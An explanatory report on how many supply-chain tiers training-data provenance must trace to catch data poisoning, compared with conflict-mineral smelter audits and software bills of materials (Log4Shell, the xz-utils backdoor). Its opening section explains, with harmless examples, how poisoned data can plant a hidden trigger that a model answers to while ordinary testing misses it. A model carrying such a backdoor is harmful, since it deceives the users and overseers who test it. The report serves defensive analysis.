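# How many tiers deep must training data provenance go to catch poisoning?

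## What counts as a tier, and what provenance can catch

Training data provenance is the record of where an AI model's training data came from, who handled it and what they did to it. The companies that train large language models, the programs behind chatbots, write little of that data themselves. They copy text from the web, download published datasets, buy from vendors, and generate text with other models. This is far more text than anyone could read. FineWeb, a public collection of refined web text, contains 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 44 terabytes, according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026). Someone who adds text at any point in this process may be able to change how the finished model behaves, and the developer may know only its direct supplier.

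Lineage is the part of provenance that records which datasets or models another one was derived from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction, in which lineage covers sources, transformations and destinations, and provenance adds who created the data, under what authority and with what rights attached. For poisoning, who created the data matters most, because poisoned files are planted deliberately.

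### One page and its six hand-offs

Suppose a retired engineer writes a page on removing limescale from kettles and posts it on a hobby website. Years later, a developer trains a model on that page.

| Tier | Who | What they do with the kettle page |
|---|---|---|
| – | Developer | Trains a model on the vendor's package |
| 1 | Vendor | Bundles the home-repair dataset with two others and sells the package |
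| 2 | University group | Picks out pages on home repair and publishes them as a derived dataset |
| 3 | Corpus publisher | Takes the archive, strips menus and adverts, drops spam and duplicates |
| 4 | Crawl archive | Copies the page along with billions of others |
| 5 | Hobby website | Hosts the page and lets members edit it |
| 6 | Retired engineer | Writes the page |

A tier is one hand-off, counted back from the developer who trains the model. The direct supplier is tier 1, and the engineer is tier 6. Work that one organisation does in-house adds no tier, so the corpus publisher can run a dozen filters and still be tier 3.

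Because of that last rule, counting tiers differs from how engineers usually draw the chain. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes a lineage graph in which every dataset or model is a point and every transformation is a link. A dozen filters, each saving its output, would add a dozen links to that graph but no tiers. Researchers have measured real dataset chains mostly by counting derivations, so their figures may differ from a count of hand-offs.

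Chains also branch and merge. The crawl archive feeds many corpora besides this one, and the vendor's package has three parents. The developer may also have crawled the hobby website directly, which would put the website at tier 1 on one route and tier 5 on the other. A tier number therefore describes a supplier's position on one route, and a supplier can have several. The shorter route can't replace the longer one, because the two copies of the page may differ. A website can change its text between crawls, and Cesarano and Monperrus point out that such a change enters the dataset unnoticed unless the collecting software recorded the state of the source at the time.

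Tiers are harder to count when the chain includes a model. Suppose the university group, instead of selecting pages, has a language model rewrite each one as a question and an answer. The engineer's sentences are gone, though some of what they taught may remain. The rewritten text now has two sources, the kettle page and the model, which has training data of its own. It is sensible to treat the model as a supplier to whoever used it and to put its training data one tier further back, but few people outside the company that built the model can examine that data. Hohensinner and colleagues describe the result as uncertainty about data sources "growing to a second layer". Data can also pass through more than one model. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) follows a worker's correction as it becomes a log entry, then part of a preference dataset (examples of which answers people prefer),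 then a tuned model, then a second model distilled from the first (trained to imitate it). Deleting the logs after ninety days does little about a model already tuned on them.

### Poison, triggers and accidents

Data poisoning means deliberately placing or altering training data to change how the resulting model behaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. In a harmless case, a member of the hobby website might edit the kettle page, and others like it, to claim that one brand of kettle never collects limescale, in the hope that chatbots will repeat it. A few such documents can sometimes be enough.

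A backdoor is harmful behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. In the NIST glossary's example, the trigger is a small square of white pixels, and the attacker trains an image classifier to give any picture containing the square a label the attacker chose. A harmless version of the kettle example would be a set of pages in which a nonsense word always comes just before an answer in rhyme. A model that learned the pattern would rhyme whenever a user typed the word and would otherwise answer normally. Vassilev and colleagues add that the trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, or people would notice the odd behaviour. For the same reason, a tester who does not know the nonsense word sees a model that works. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that a backdoor "remain[s] dormant during normal testing" in *Trojans in Artificial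 Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on the subject.

Contamination is unwanted material that enters training data without anyone intending an attack. Suppose the hobby website publishes a quiz on appliance care with the answers underneath, and a research group later uses the quiz to grade language models. If a model's training data included the page, it also included the answers, so the model's score is a poor measure of what it can work out. To keep such measurements accurate, *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies, recommends dividing data into training, development and evaluation sets with no overlap.

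Contamination and poisoning differ only in intent, which is not visible in a file. The claim about the kettle brand could be sabotage, advertising or an honest mistake. In each case the developer would remove the page and perhaps retrain, but a developer who finds sabotage also has reason to distrust everything else from the same source.

Vassilev and colleagues use the term model poisoning for attacks that alter the model itself, for instance by publishing a ready-made model with a backdoor for others to build on. A complete record of every document the developer collected would not show this kind of attack, unless the borrowed model also counts as a supplier.

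### Depth, breadth and granularity

The terms used here for how much a record covers come from food tracing. *Traceability in the U.S. Food Supply* (Golan, Krissoff and colleagues, 2004), a study for the USDA Economic Research Service, compared tracing systems by their depth, breadth and precision. Depth is how far back or forward a system tracks, which for training data means how many tiers. Precision depends mostly on the size of the unit tracked, such as a whole feedlot or a single cow. The equivalent for training data is granularity, meaning whether the record names datasets, websites or single documents. The study defined breadth as the amount of information a system records about each product. Here, breadth means how many suppliers the record covers at each tier, because for training data that is harder to get than information about each product.

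A record can be good on one of these measures and bad on the others. The vendor might trace the home-repair dataset back to the engineer but have nothing on the other two datasets in the package, which makes its record deep but narrow. Or it might name every source dataset back to the crawl archive but none of the websites. Data cards, the summary sheets that many publishers attach to datasets, tend to be coarse in this way. *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD* (2026) notes that they describe the dataset as a whole and leave out the origin and changes of individual items. If a card names only the crawl archive, a developer looking for one doctored page still has a few billion pages to search.

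How far back a record must go depends on what the buyer wants to know. Golan and colleagues use coffee as an example. To show that the coffee is decaffeinated, a record need only reach back to the processing plant. To show that the beans grew in shade, it has to reach cultivation, and to show that they are not genetically engineered, it has to reach the seed. For germs, a record may only need to go back to the last "kill step", where someone cooked, treated or irradiated the product, because whatever was living on the food before then no longer matters much.

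Much of the argument over training data depends on whether it has a kill step, a stage that reliably removes poison the way boiling kills germs. If the corpus publisher at tier 3 had such a filter, nobody would need records of tiers 4 to 6 to catch poisoning. But Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poisoned items in a large body of text "may be very difficult", and NSA calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor", which makes it far less reliable than boiling.

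### Declared and verified records

A provenance record is a declaration when the vendor tells the developer that its package came from a named corpus. It is verified when someone can check that claim without trusting the vendor. Most of what buyers can get today is declarations. NSA's guidance suggests that they ask anyone who supplies a dataset or a model to certify formally that it contains no *known* compromised data. The word "known" makes this certification much weaker, because a vendor that has never checked the data can sign in good faith.

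The most common check is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. The publisher posts the code, and the buyer recomputes it and compares. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre issued jointly with agencies abroad, states that a match shows the data agrees with its source, but not whether anyone changed it before publication. If a member of the hobby website doctored the kettle page before the crawl, every hash from the archive down to the vendor would match. A digital signature also identifies the signer, but it can't reveal those earlier changes either.

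A verified dataset also doesn't prove what a developer trained on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes provenance, which can establish which datasets were eligible for training, from cryptographic proofs, which can show which batches of data the training run used. This distinction matters most where a supplier is itself a model. An outsider can often rebuild ordinary software from its source code and check whether the result is identical. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this fails for trained models because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines give different weights (the numbers that make up the model), so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. An attacker who controls the training cluster can therefore issue a valid provenance record for a poisoned run.

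Even if every link checked out, the developer would know for certain only that a real engineer wrote the page and that nobody changed it afterwards. It would still not know whether the engineer was right about limescale, or had planted the nonsense word himself. A page can be bad despite a complete record, or good without one. Golan and colleagues say much the same of food, where tracing systems do not in themselves make anything safer. A record is useful when combined with other information, such as a source's bad history, a file that fails to match its hash, or a model that has started to rhyme.

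### Three different jobs

"Catching" poison can mean keeping it out, detecting it, or tracing where it came from and where else it went, and each of these requires different records.

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposes preventing poisoning before training with cryptographic checks on the data's origin and integrity, as an alternative to algorithms that look for suspicious items. These checks protect data only from tampering that happens after it is first signed, so they cover only the tiers downstream of that signature. They do nothing against a dishonest author unless the developer also has grounds for refusing that author's work. NCSC-NZ nonetheless rates preventive measures for data as often more effective than detection.

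Detection means noticing that something is wrong, in the data or in the model's behaviour. The evidence is mostly in the content, but provenance records help by letting a developer sort documents by source and check whether one source's contribution looks odd or makes the model worse. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues built an early defence of this kind in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. Granularity matters more than depth here, because a developer can sort pages by which of ten thousand websites they came from, but not by an archive they all passed through.

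Trace-back starts from a discovered fault and follows the records upstream to its source. *Poison Forensics* (2021) describes a procedure in which the investigator starts with an input that triggers the bad behaviour, looks for the training examples responsible, and then uses logs of where those examples came from to identify who supplied them. *Delta-Influence* (2024) adds a repair step that removes the examples' influence from the model. Finding the examples is a statistical problem that has little to do with provenance, but tracing them to their source depends on how many tiers the logs cover. Logs that stop at tier 1 identify only the vendor. With logs that reach tier 5, the developer can learn that the hobby website lets anyone edit its pages, and can remove everything else that came from that site.

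Once the doctored page is found, everyone else who used the corpus needs to be traced too, because they also received it. Cesarano and Monperrus define traceability as being able to list and verify all of an item's ancestors and descendants. The developer's own records cover only ancestors. To warn the others, the corpus publisher would have to know who downloaded its files, and each downloader would have to know who downloaded files from them. Such records are hard to reconstruct afterwards, so *Expertise capture in workplace AI* proposes that each step write its own entry as it runs.

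The number of tiers a record must cover depends on what the record is for, how far up the chain an attacker can get in, and whether there is a reliable check between that point and the developer. Every extra tier costs money and requires suppliers to disclose information they may prefer to keep private. Buyers and regulators of minerals, software and food have had to choose how many tiers to trace in their own supply chains, and they chose different depths.

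## Conflict minerals: checking the smelter instead of every supplier

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) make money from mines, for instance by charging diggers a daily fee to enter. In 2010 the US Congress tried to cut off some of that money with a disclosure rule in the Dodd-Frank Act that makes manufacturers find out where certain minerals in their products came from. Most of those manufacturers are many tiers away from any mine, so in practice they look for the smelter that processed the metal and rely on somebody else's check of the smelter.

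### What a company has to do

The law covers tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold. Tantalum goes mainly into capacitors, the small components that store energy in phones and computers. Tin goes into solder, tungsten into drill bits and cutting tools, and gold into electronics and jewellery.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US-listed companies, turned the law into a rule in 2012. *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the steps. A company first decides whether it makes, or pays others to make, products that need any of the four minerals. If it does, it conducts a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", usually by sending its suppliers a questionnaire. If the answers give it reason to believe that the minerals came from the DRC or one of nine neighbouring countries, and not from scrap, it must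 do due diligence. This means investigating the minerals' source and chain of custody under a recognised framework and trying to establish whether armed groups benefited. The company files its results publicly each year on Form SD, and adds a longer report if it did due diligence.

The rule only requires disclosure. According to Kavanagh in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*, a company whose purchases turn out to have supported the conflict has to report it but faces no sanction.

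Even the reporting duty has shrunk. In 2014 an appeals court held that the government could not make companies declare that their products had not been found "DRC conflict free". SEC staff then told companies that they needed an independent audit of their due diligence only if they chose to call a product conflict free. In 2017 the staff added that they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that left out the due diligence disclosure. Of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023, seven included an audit. Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports no notable regulatory change since 2017, so companies still had to file in 2026.

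### Why companies stop at the smelter

Suppose a phone company buys circuit boards from a contract manufacturer (tier 1). The manufacturer gets its capacitors from a distributor (tier 2), the distributor gets them from a capacitor maker (tier 3), and the capacitor maker buys tantalum from a smelter (tier 4). An exporter, a local trader and a mine are further up the chain, at tiers 5, 6 and 7. This chain covers only one component. A company may work with about 1,000 suppliers across its tiers, according to an industry representative whom GAO interviewed. Some electronic parts go back and forth between the same two or three factories before moving on.

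Asking each supplier about its own suppliers runs into ordinary problems. Some distributors refuse to fill in the questionnaire because they don't manufacture anything. Other suppliers answer for their whole catalogue, so a phone company is told about smelters whose metal may not be in its phones. An estimated 43% of companies that filed in 2023 reported incomplete or inaccurate answers as a difficulty.

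Starting from the mines is no easier. A DRC official estimated that 4,000 to 5,000 mines produce the four minerals. Many are remote, and some are dangerous to visit. Inspection teams reached only about two-thirds of the country's small-scale sites between 2017 and 2021.

Between the mines and the factories, though, the ore must be processed before it can be used in a capacitor, and a limited number of smelters and refiners worldwide do this. GAO calls them a "choke point". The general term is a control point, a stage where a supply chain narrows to a few actors, so that checking them covers most of what passes through.

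A control point lets companies divide the work. The phone company surveys its suppliers only until it has the names of the smelters, then looks those names up on a list of smelters that have passed an audit. The smelter and its auditor handle everything further back, often using a tagging scheme. Ore from an approved mine goes into a bag with an identifying tag that documents its journey to the point of export.

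The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, built this division of labour into its guidance on minerals. Under the guidance, companies should set up management systems, assess and respond to supply chain risks, have independent auditors examine the due diligence of smelters and refiners, and report every year. An estimated 94% of the companies that did due diligence in 2023 followed the guidance. The Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body, runs a programme in which outside assessors audit each smelter's management and purchasing. About 79% of filers used data from such a programme.

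The SEC had accepted the shortcut from the beginning. Its commentary on the rule allows a company to stop at the inquiry stage if it has reasonably reliable statements that name the processing facilities and show that the minerals came from outside the region. If a recognised industry group has audited a facility and designated it conflict free, the company may treat the statements as true.

The European Union's regulation, which took effect in January 2021, requires EU importers of the four metals to meet the OECD's standards. It applies to conflict-affected and high-risk areas in general, whereas the US rule names ten countries. In the phone example, the US rule applies to the phone company, while the EU regulation would apply to whoever brings the tantalum into Europe, quite possibly a direct customer of the smelter. Some smelters have left the audit programmes, and some argue that they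 need not take part because the US rule does not apply to many of their direct customers. The EU regulation puts pressure on some of those customers, at least for metal bound for Europe.

### What companies found out

To see how much companies learn this way, GAO drew a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 filings made in 2023. Its estimates have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. After the inquiry stage, an estimated 63% of companies had a preliminary answer about origin: 47% thought their minerals may have come from the DRC or its neighbours, 15% thought they had not, and 1% had used only scrap or recycled metal. About 94% of filers went on to due diligence. In the end, an estimated 62% of these could not determine whether their minerals came from the region, another 33% concluded that they may have, and none ruled it out.

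For 2022, GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2023) gives 51% and 53%, from a sample of the same size with the same margin. Its short summary describes the 51% as companies whose minerals may have come from the region, and Kavanagh repeats this, but the fuller text counts companies that reached any preliminary answer. With margins that wide, the move from 53% to 62% could be chance. The rise since 2020, when GAO put the figure at 44%, is less likely to be. But only about 78% of companies did due diligence in 2020, and those that have started since may have had messier supply chains, which could explain the rise. Newer figures may not appear for a long time, because the 2024 report was the last that the law required.

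A company that can't name the country its minerals came from may still have followed the procedure correctly. Smelters treat their sources as commercial secrets, so some audit programmes tell buyers only whether a smelter sources from high-risk or low-risk countries, and others publish one combined list of countries for all the smelters they audit. The phone company gets a pass mark for tier 4 but very little information about tiers 5 to 7, so the method itself probably accounts for some of that 62%. Only 15% of the companies that did due diligence could say whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of those companies said the minerals had not.

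### Violence and tracking

GAO examined whether the rule had reduced violence in eastern DRC, as Congress intended. It compared areas the rule was likely to affect most with areas it was likely to affect less, from July 2004 to December 2022, accounting for mineral prices, earlier violence and other differences. It found no evidence that violence fell. Violence spread around small-scale gold mines. In the average affected territory with gold mines, the rule was associated with a 43 to 95% increase in the likelihood of a violent event in any given month.

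The SEC disputed parts of the method, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change its findings. But the "most affected" territories include those where the DRC's president banned mining for about six months from September 2010, just after Congress passed the law, so the effects of the ban and the law are hard to separate.

Defenders of the rule reply that tracking improved, which is a more realistic goal for a disclosure rule. Industry representatives told GAO that companies now demand compliance from their suppliers, and one company reported dropping every smelter that did not meet the audit standard. The State Department reported in 2017 that armed groups had a smaller presence around tantalum, tin and tungsten mines than before. Experts also said they would not expect the rule alone to reduce violence much, because armed groups have other sources of income. For example, the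 Rwandan-backed group M23 was making about $27,000 a month in 2022 by taxing people who carried goods on foot across one border crossing.

The two sets of findings are compatible. A 2024 study by Bok Baik and colleagues, which GAO cites, found that after companies began filing, conflict became less likely in areas with tantalum, tin and tungsten mines and more likely in areas with gold mines. Armed groups seem to have moved from the minerals that buyers could trace to gold, which was mostly untraceable.

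### Getting past the smelter

Gold is valuable in small amounts, easy to carry and easy to melt. The other three minerals leave the mine with rock that can help identify their origin, but gold separates easily from the rock around it. UN investigators reported in 2019 that most gold from the DRC's small-scale mines left the country illegally through its neighbours, usually for Dubai. Taxes are part of the reason. IMPACT, a non-governmental organisation, estimated that exporting this gold legally cost 12% or 19% of its value, depending on the province. Most of the gold ends up in jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the US rule does not cover, so auditing the refiners that supply American electronics companies does little about that trade.

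Mixing is a problem for all four minerals. Smelters and refiners usually mix material from different origins, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *DRC* (2026), and afterwards nobody can say which mine supplied the tantalum in a particular capacitor. Mixing can also happen earlier, when smuggled ore joins a legal consignment, and then even an honest smelter has no clean batch to set aside. A test can now compare the composition of gold with samples from the mine it supposedly came from. The test checks the material instead of the paperwork, but is unlikely to help much once someone has melted gold from several sources together.

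Tagging schemes are meant to keep smuggled ore from reaching smelters. The most detailed recent evidence that they fail comes from *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026), for which the campaign group Global Witness spent a year following coltan, the ore of tantalum, out of eastern DRC. Much of it came from mines at Rubaya, which produce around 15% of the world's tantalum and which M23 has controlled since April 2024. Smugglers take the coltan into Rwanda, where a large share of it is laundered through ITSCI, a tagging scheme that many international companies rely on. Global Witness identified seven companies that ship 85% of Rwanda's coltan exports and concluded from interviews with smugglers that at least five of them buy conflict coltan and sell it through middlemen to smelters in China and Kazakhstan.

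All eight smelters that process Rwandan coltan had passed the Responsible Minerals Initiative's audits, according to the summary published with a response from Amazon (2026), one of the companies Global Witness had contacted. When asked about one of these smelters, Samsung said it had no concerns and referred to the smelter's audit.

UN investigators had already reported in 2024 that M23 and other armed groups controlled the minerals trade in part of the same province, and that some of the ore went to Rwanda, whose tantalum exports had risen by 50% in a year. Their findings support Global Witness's account, which needs support because smugglers may be unreliable witnesses and the group has campaigned on this trade for years. ITSCI (2026) replied that it would review any new information, and that the OECD's guidance favours staying engaged where a company can reduce a risk but calls for withdrawal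 where armed groups are involved. Responsible Minerals Initiative's *RMI Statement Regarding Global Witness Report on Coltan* (2026) acknowledges "serious incentives" to get round the formal system and points to three years of extra guidance and training for smelters and assessors.

More auditor training may not help if the tag was false before the bag left Rwanda, because even a careful auditor will find a valid tag for every bag in the smelter's records. Similarly, a hash computed after someone has doctored a page will match the doctored page.

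There are about as few exporters (seven) as smelters (eight), and the exporters are closer to the mine, so they look like a better place for a check. But if five of the seven are buying smuggled ore, they also have the most to hide from an auditor.

### The cost so far

In June 2026 the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked the President to end, revise or waive the US rule. They wrote that compliance cost $709 million and took six million staff hours. They had reason to choose large figures because they oppose the rule, and these come from a 2015 newspaper article, so they can only cover the early filings. Divided among the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014, the figures come to about $537,000 and 4,500 hours each, for a system in which companies can stop tracing at the smelter.

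The reporting requirement also hurt people who filed no reports. The letter quotes a Rwandan official who told Congress that the result was an "Africa-free" market instead of a "conflict-free" one, because buyers found it easier to avoid the region than to trace minerals through it. A 2023 study that GAO describes found 42 to 51% fewer workers at the tantalum, tin and tungsten mines it covered, and its author suggests that miners who lost their income had more reason to join armed groups.

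The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 7085* (2026) would repeal the rule. A House committee approved the bill by 30 votes to 24 in January, according to wtfvote.us' *To amend the Securities Exchange Act of 1934* (2026). The bill went to the full House in March.

### What a data supplier would need

A data supplier could be a control point like the smelter only if most data had to pass through it. Metal has to go through a smelter, but text can reach a developer by other routes. In the kettle example, the developer could skip the crawl archive and copy the hobby website directly, so the archive is a control point only for developers who use it and nothing else. Companies whose models many others build on may be closer to the smelter's position, since a large number of AI models descend from a few.

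The supplier would also have to let auditors in. Smelters do this largely because customers might otherwise drop them, and some left the audit programmes when they saw no such pressure. A vendor that sells to a few large developers faces similar pressure, but a university group that gives its dataset away has no sales to lose and may have no money for an audit.

After metal leaves the smelter, factories reshape it, and any fresh ore has to go through a smelter too. But anyone downstream of a corpus publisher can add documents to the training data. A matching hash would cover only the publisher's corpus, and the vendor's other two datasets would need their own checks.

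Smelting is also not a kill step. It does nothing to the money that M23 has already collected, and it removes much of the evidence of where the ore came from, so the audit can be no more reliable than the records that arrive with the bags. A corpus publisher, by contrast, can combine billions of pages and still keep the web address and collection date of each one. But it would have to pass those details on, and it could easily decide, as smelters have, that its sources are confidential.

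The standard would also have to be higher for training data. Armed groups earn roughly in proportion to the ore they sell, so an audit that kept out 95% of conflict coltan would cost M23 most of its coltan income. But poisoning can work with a few documents, so a filter that removed 95% of the pages containing the nonsense word might still leave enough to teach the model to rhyme.

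## Software: listing every component, with no minimum depth

Programmers write only part of the code in the products they sell. For routine jobs such as reading a date or recording an error, they download ready-made components, which often use other components. Electronics makers can stop tracing tantalum at the smelter, but a security flaw can enter a program through a component at any depth. In July 2026, agencies from the United States and 13 other countries published guidance that asks suppliers to list every component.

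### What the list records

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the work on the new guidance, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). Under this guidance, the list should give each component's name, version, producer, licence and hash, and at least one identifier that a computer can look up in other databases. It should also show which components depend on which others.

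Suppose a company sells an app that switches on a kettle.

| Level | Component | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Timer | – |
| 1 | Account manager | Web toolkit |
| 2 | Web toolkit | Error reporter |
| 3 | Error reporter | Logging library |
| 4 | Logging library | – |

The company chose only the timer and the account manager. The other three are transitive dependencies, components that a product uses only because one of its other components needs them. If someone finds a flaw in the logging library, a list of top-level components won't show the company that its app has the flaw too. A full list shows the library at level 4 and the chain of components that required it.

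In a real product, the dependencies form a tangled graph because several components may need the same library, sometimes in different versions. Alrich (2022) points out in a blog post that component B can depend on component A while another copy of A in the same product depends on B. Levels also do not correspond exactly to tiers, because one organisation may publish several packages that depend on one another, so five levels could involve only three hand-offs between organisations.

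A full list of components can be long. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects that developers use to build and run AI systems. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 transitive packages.

### From the top level to every level

In 2021 NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, published the first US baseline, *The Minimum Elements for an SBOM*. It recommended listing all transitive dependencies but required only the top-level ones, with enough detail for a reader to find the rest. NTIA explained that suppliers might have trouble getting deeper information from their own suppliers, but expected this to improve as more of them produced lists. A year later Alrich still thought it was very hard for a supplier to learn about anything beyond the first layer.

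In its 2026 guidance, CISA asks suppliers to list all components, including transitive ones, and says, "There is no minimum depth." It means that suppliers should not stop at any particular level, rather than that a shallow list is enough. They should also cover the full breadth of the product. CISA explains that the 2021 minimum was based on what tools could do at the time, not on what people needed to know to make security decisions. The guidance is not legally binding.

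It does include a practical test. When someone reports a new flaw, recipients whose list does not contain the flawed component should be able to conclude that they are unaffected. That conclusion would be wrong if the component were present at level 4 but missing from the list. NTIA had already noted that proving a component's absence takes a complete or nearly complete graph, so the test requires full depth.

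Suppliers will still have gaps, and CISA asks them to mark each one as either unknown or withheld. The 2021 version had a single category, "known unknowns". Separating the two shows buyers which missing information they can press a supplier for. Conflict-mineral filings lack this distinction, so when a company reports that it could not determine where its tantalum came from, readers can't tell how many smelters withheld the information and how many suppliers didn't have it.

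But a supplier can't mark a component as unknown if it doesn't know the component exists. CISA asks for a digital signature, which shows who made the list and that nobody has changed it since, but its guidance doesn't cover checking whether the list is accurate or complete. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* makes this criticism in its headline. CISA does suggest that recipients use tools to examine the finished program for unlisted components. Without such a check, recipients have to rely on the supplier's thoroughness to conclude that an unlisted component is absent.

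The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is binding but requires less depth. Manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU must draw up an SBOM "covering at the very least the top-level dependencies". They do not have to publish it, so customers may never see it. Market surveillance authorities would receive it on request, according to a European Commission presentation (2023) on the draft law. Manufacturers have had to report certain incidents and flaws since September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a note by the law firm Orrick.

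The Act may still lead companies to check deeper than its stated minimum. Where their risk assessment makes it applicable, they must also sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and a company that looks only at level 1 would struggle to know whether its products met that requirement. It may get little help from further up the chain, because the Act mostly doesn't cover volunteers who publish free components and make no money from them.

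### Log4Shell: a flaw five levels down

Log4j is a free Java component that keeps a log of what a program does. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers accepted a contributed feature that let log messages look up outside data. Eight years later an engineer at Alibaba reported that attackers could abuse the feature. If an attacker got a program to log a specially written message, the program would fetch the attacker's code and run it. The flaw, known as Log4Shell, became public on 9 December 2021.

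Companies and governments then had to find out where they were using Log4j. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, there was no list of Log4j's users or of the products that contained it. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, about 16 years of full-time work for one person. The organisations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j.

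Java packages in the public repository Maven Central declare their dependencies, so outsiders could count some of the damage. Google (2021) found that 35,863 packages, more than 8% of the repository, depended on the affected Log4j code. Log4j was more than one level down in over 80% of them, five levels down in a majority, and nine levels down in some. Google later cut the total to about 17,000 packages because only one of two Log4j parts turned out to have the flaw. The depth figures come from the first count.

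A top-level list would therefore have omitted Log4j in about four out of five packages. A reader could have found it by working through each component's own list, as NTIA intended, but only if every supplier in the chain had published one.

Depth also slows repairs. Java developers usually specify an exact version of each component they use, so in the kettle example, the error reporter's developers would have to adopt the repaired library and publish a new version, then the web toolkit's developers would have to do the same, and so on up to the app. After a week, about 13% of the packages in Google's first count had a fixed version.

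*Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) measured this delay for 2,676 known flaws and more than 132,000 Java projects. A package's level is the number of steps between it and the flawed component, which is level 0.

| Level | Mean days until fixed | Median days until fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 215 | 65 |
| 1 | 429 | 140 |
| 2 | 597 | 334 |
| 4 | 1,104 | 584 |
| 10 | 2,075 | 1,822 |

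Each extra level added about six months. At level 4, where the kettle app is, the average package waited 1,104 days, or about three years. Przymus and colleagues attribute this to delays adding up along the chain, since each package took only two or three months on average to release a fixed version after its last faulty one. But those delays add up to about 490 days at level 4, less than half the total wait. Packages probably spent the rest of the time releasing new versions that still contained the flaw, which the two-to-three-month figure doesn't count.

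Some levels hold up fixes more than others. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023) traced the routes along which an available fix had failed to spread. Packages that used the flawed component directly blocked 35% of these routes, almost as many as packages at levels 2 to 15 combined (37%). In a simulation of Log4Shell, letting direct users accept compatible newer versions cut the number of vulnerable releases by 46%, and extending this down to level 10 cut it by 90%. Direct users therefore have a large effect on whether a fix spreads, but nobody knows which packages they will be until someone finds the flaw.

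If its list is deep enough to show the logging library, the kettle company can override its suppliers' choice and install the repaired version itself. This is fiddly, and 86% of the Java projects that overrode components with known flaws still chose at least one vulnerable version. The override also doesn't protect anyone who builds on the product. A model developer could remove a poisoned page more easily, because it holds the final copy of the data and wouldn't have to wait for the vendor or the university group. It would need document-level records to do so, and deleting the page would not fix a model already trained on it.

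By mid-2022, attackers had exploited Log4Shell less than many experts had feared. The Cyber Safety Review Board nevertheless called it an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. Attackers were still exploiting it in 2025, according to measurements cited in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

### xz-utils: an accurate list of a poisoned component

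Log4Shell was an accident. The backdoor in xz-utils was deliberate, and a complete list would have done nothing to keep it out.

xz-utils is a set of tools for compressing files that comes with most Linux systems. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending improvements to its volunteer maintainer, and over the next two years gained enough trust to publish releases. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, from February and March 2024, contained a backdoor. On some Linux systems the program that handles remote logins loads code from xz-utils, and there the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on the machine. The key did the same job as the trigger in a poisoned model. Testers who didn't have it saw logins that worked.

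Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing a database's speed when he noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and using too much processor time. He traced the delay to xz-utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024. The bad versions had mostly reached test editions of Linux and editions that adopt new releases quickly. Most servers run editions that update more slowly and still had an older version. Quick updating, which would have helped with Log4Shell, brought this backdoor in sooner.

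An SBOM for one of these systems would have correctly listed xz-utils 5.6.1, its real producer, and a hash that matched the official release. The attacker had hidden the main malicious code in what looked like sample files for testing compression, and the 2026 guidance allows suppliers to leave out files that are not code. The SBOM would have become useful after Freund published his message, when administrators had to find the machines with the two bad versions.

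### Signed builds and trusted insiders

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that Google started and an industry foundation now maintains, is designed to catch tampering between the source code and the finished program. The build service issues a statement, called build provenance, that identifies the source code, how the service built the program and the hash of the result. The first level of SLSA's build rules requires only that this statement exist. The second requires a hosted service to generate and sign it. The third also requires the service to prevent anyone running a build from reaching the signing key or interfering with other builds. A buyer can check the statement and reject any package that did not come from the expected source.

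How much this helps depends on where the attacker gets in. Cesarano and Monperrus report that early in 2026, attackers used a compromised component in the release process of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to language models, to publish a version that stole users' credentials. Attackers who steal a publishing password and upload a package from their own computer can't produce the right signed statement, but those who can change the source before the build starts may get a valid signature on a bad release.

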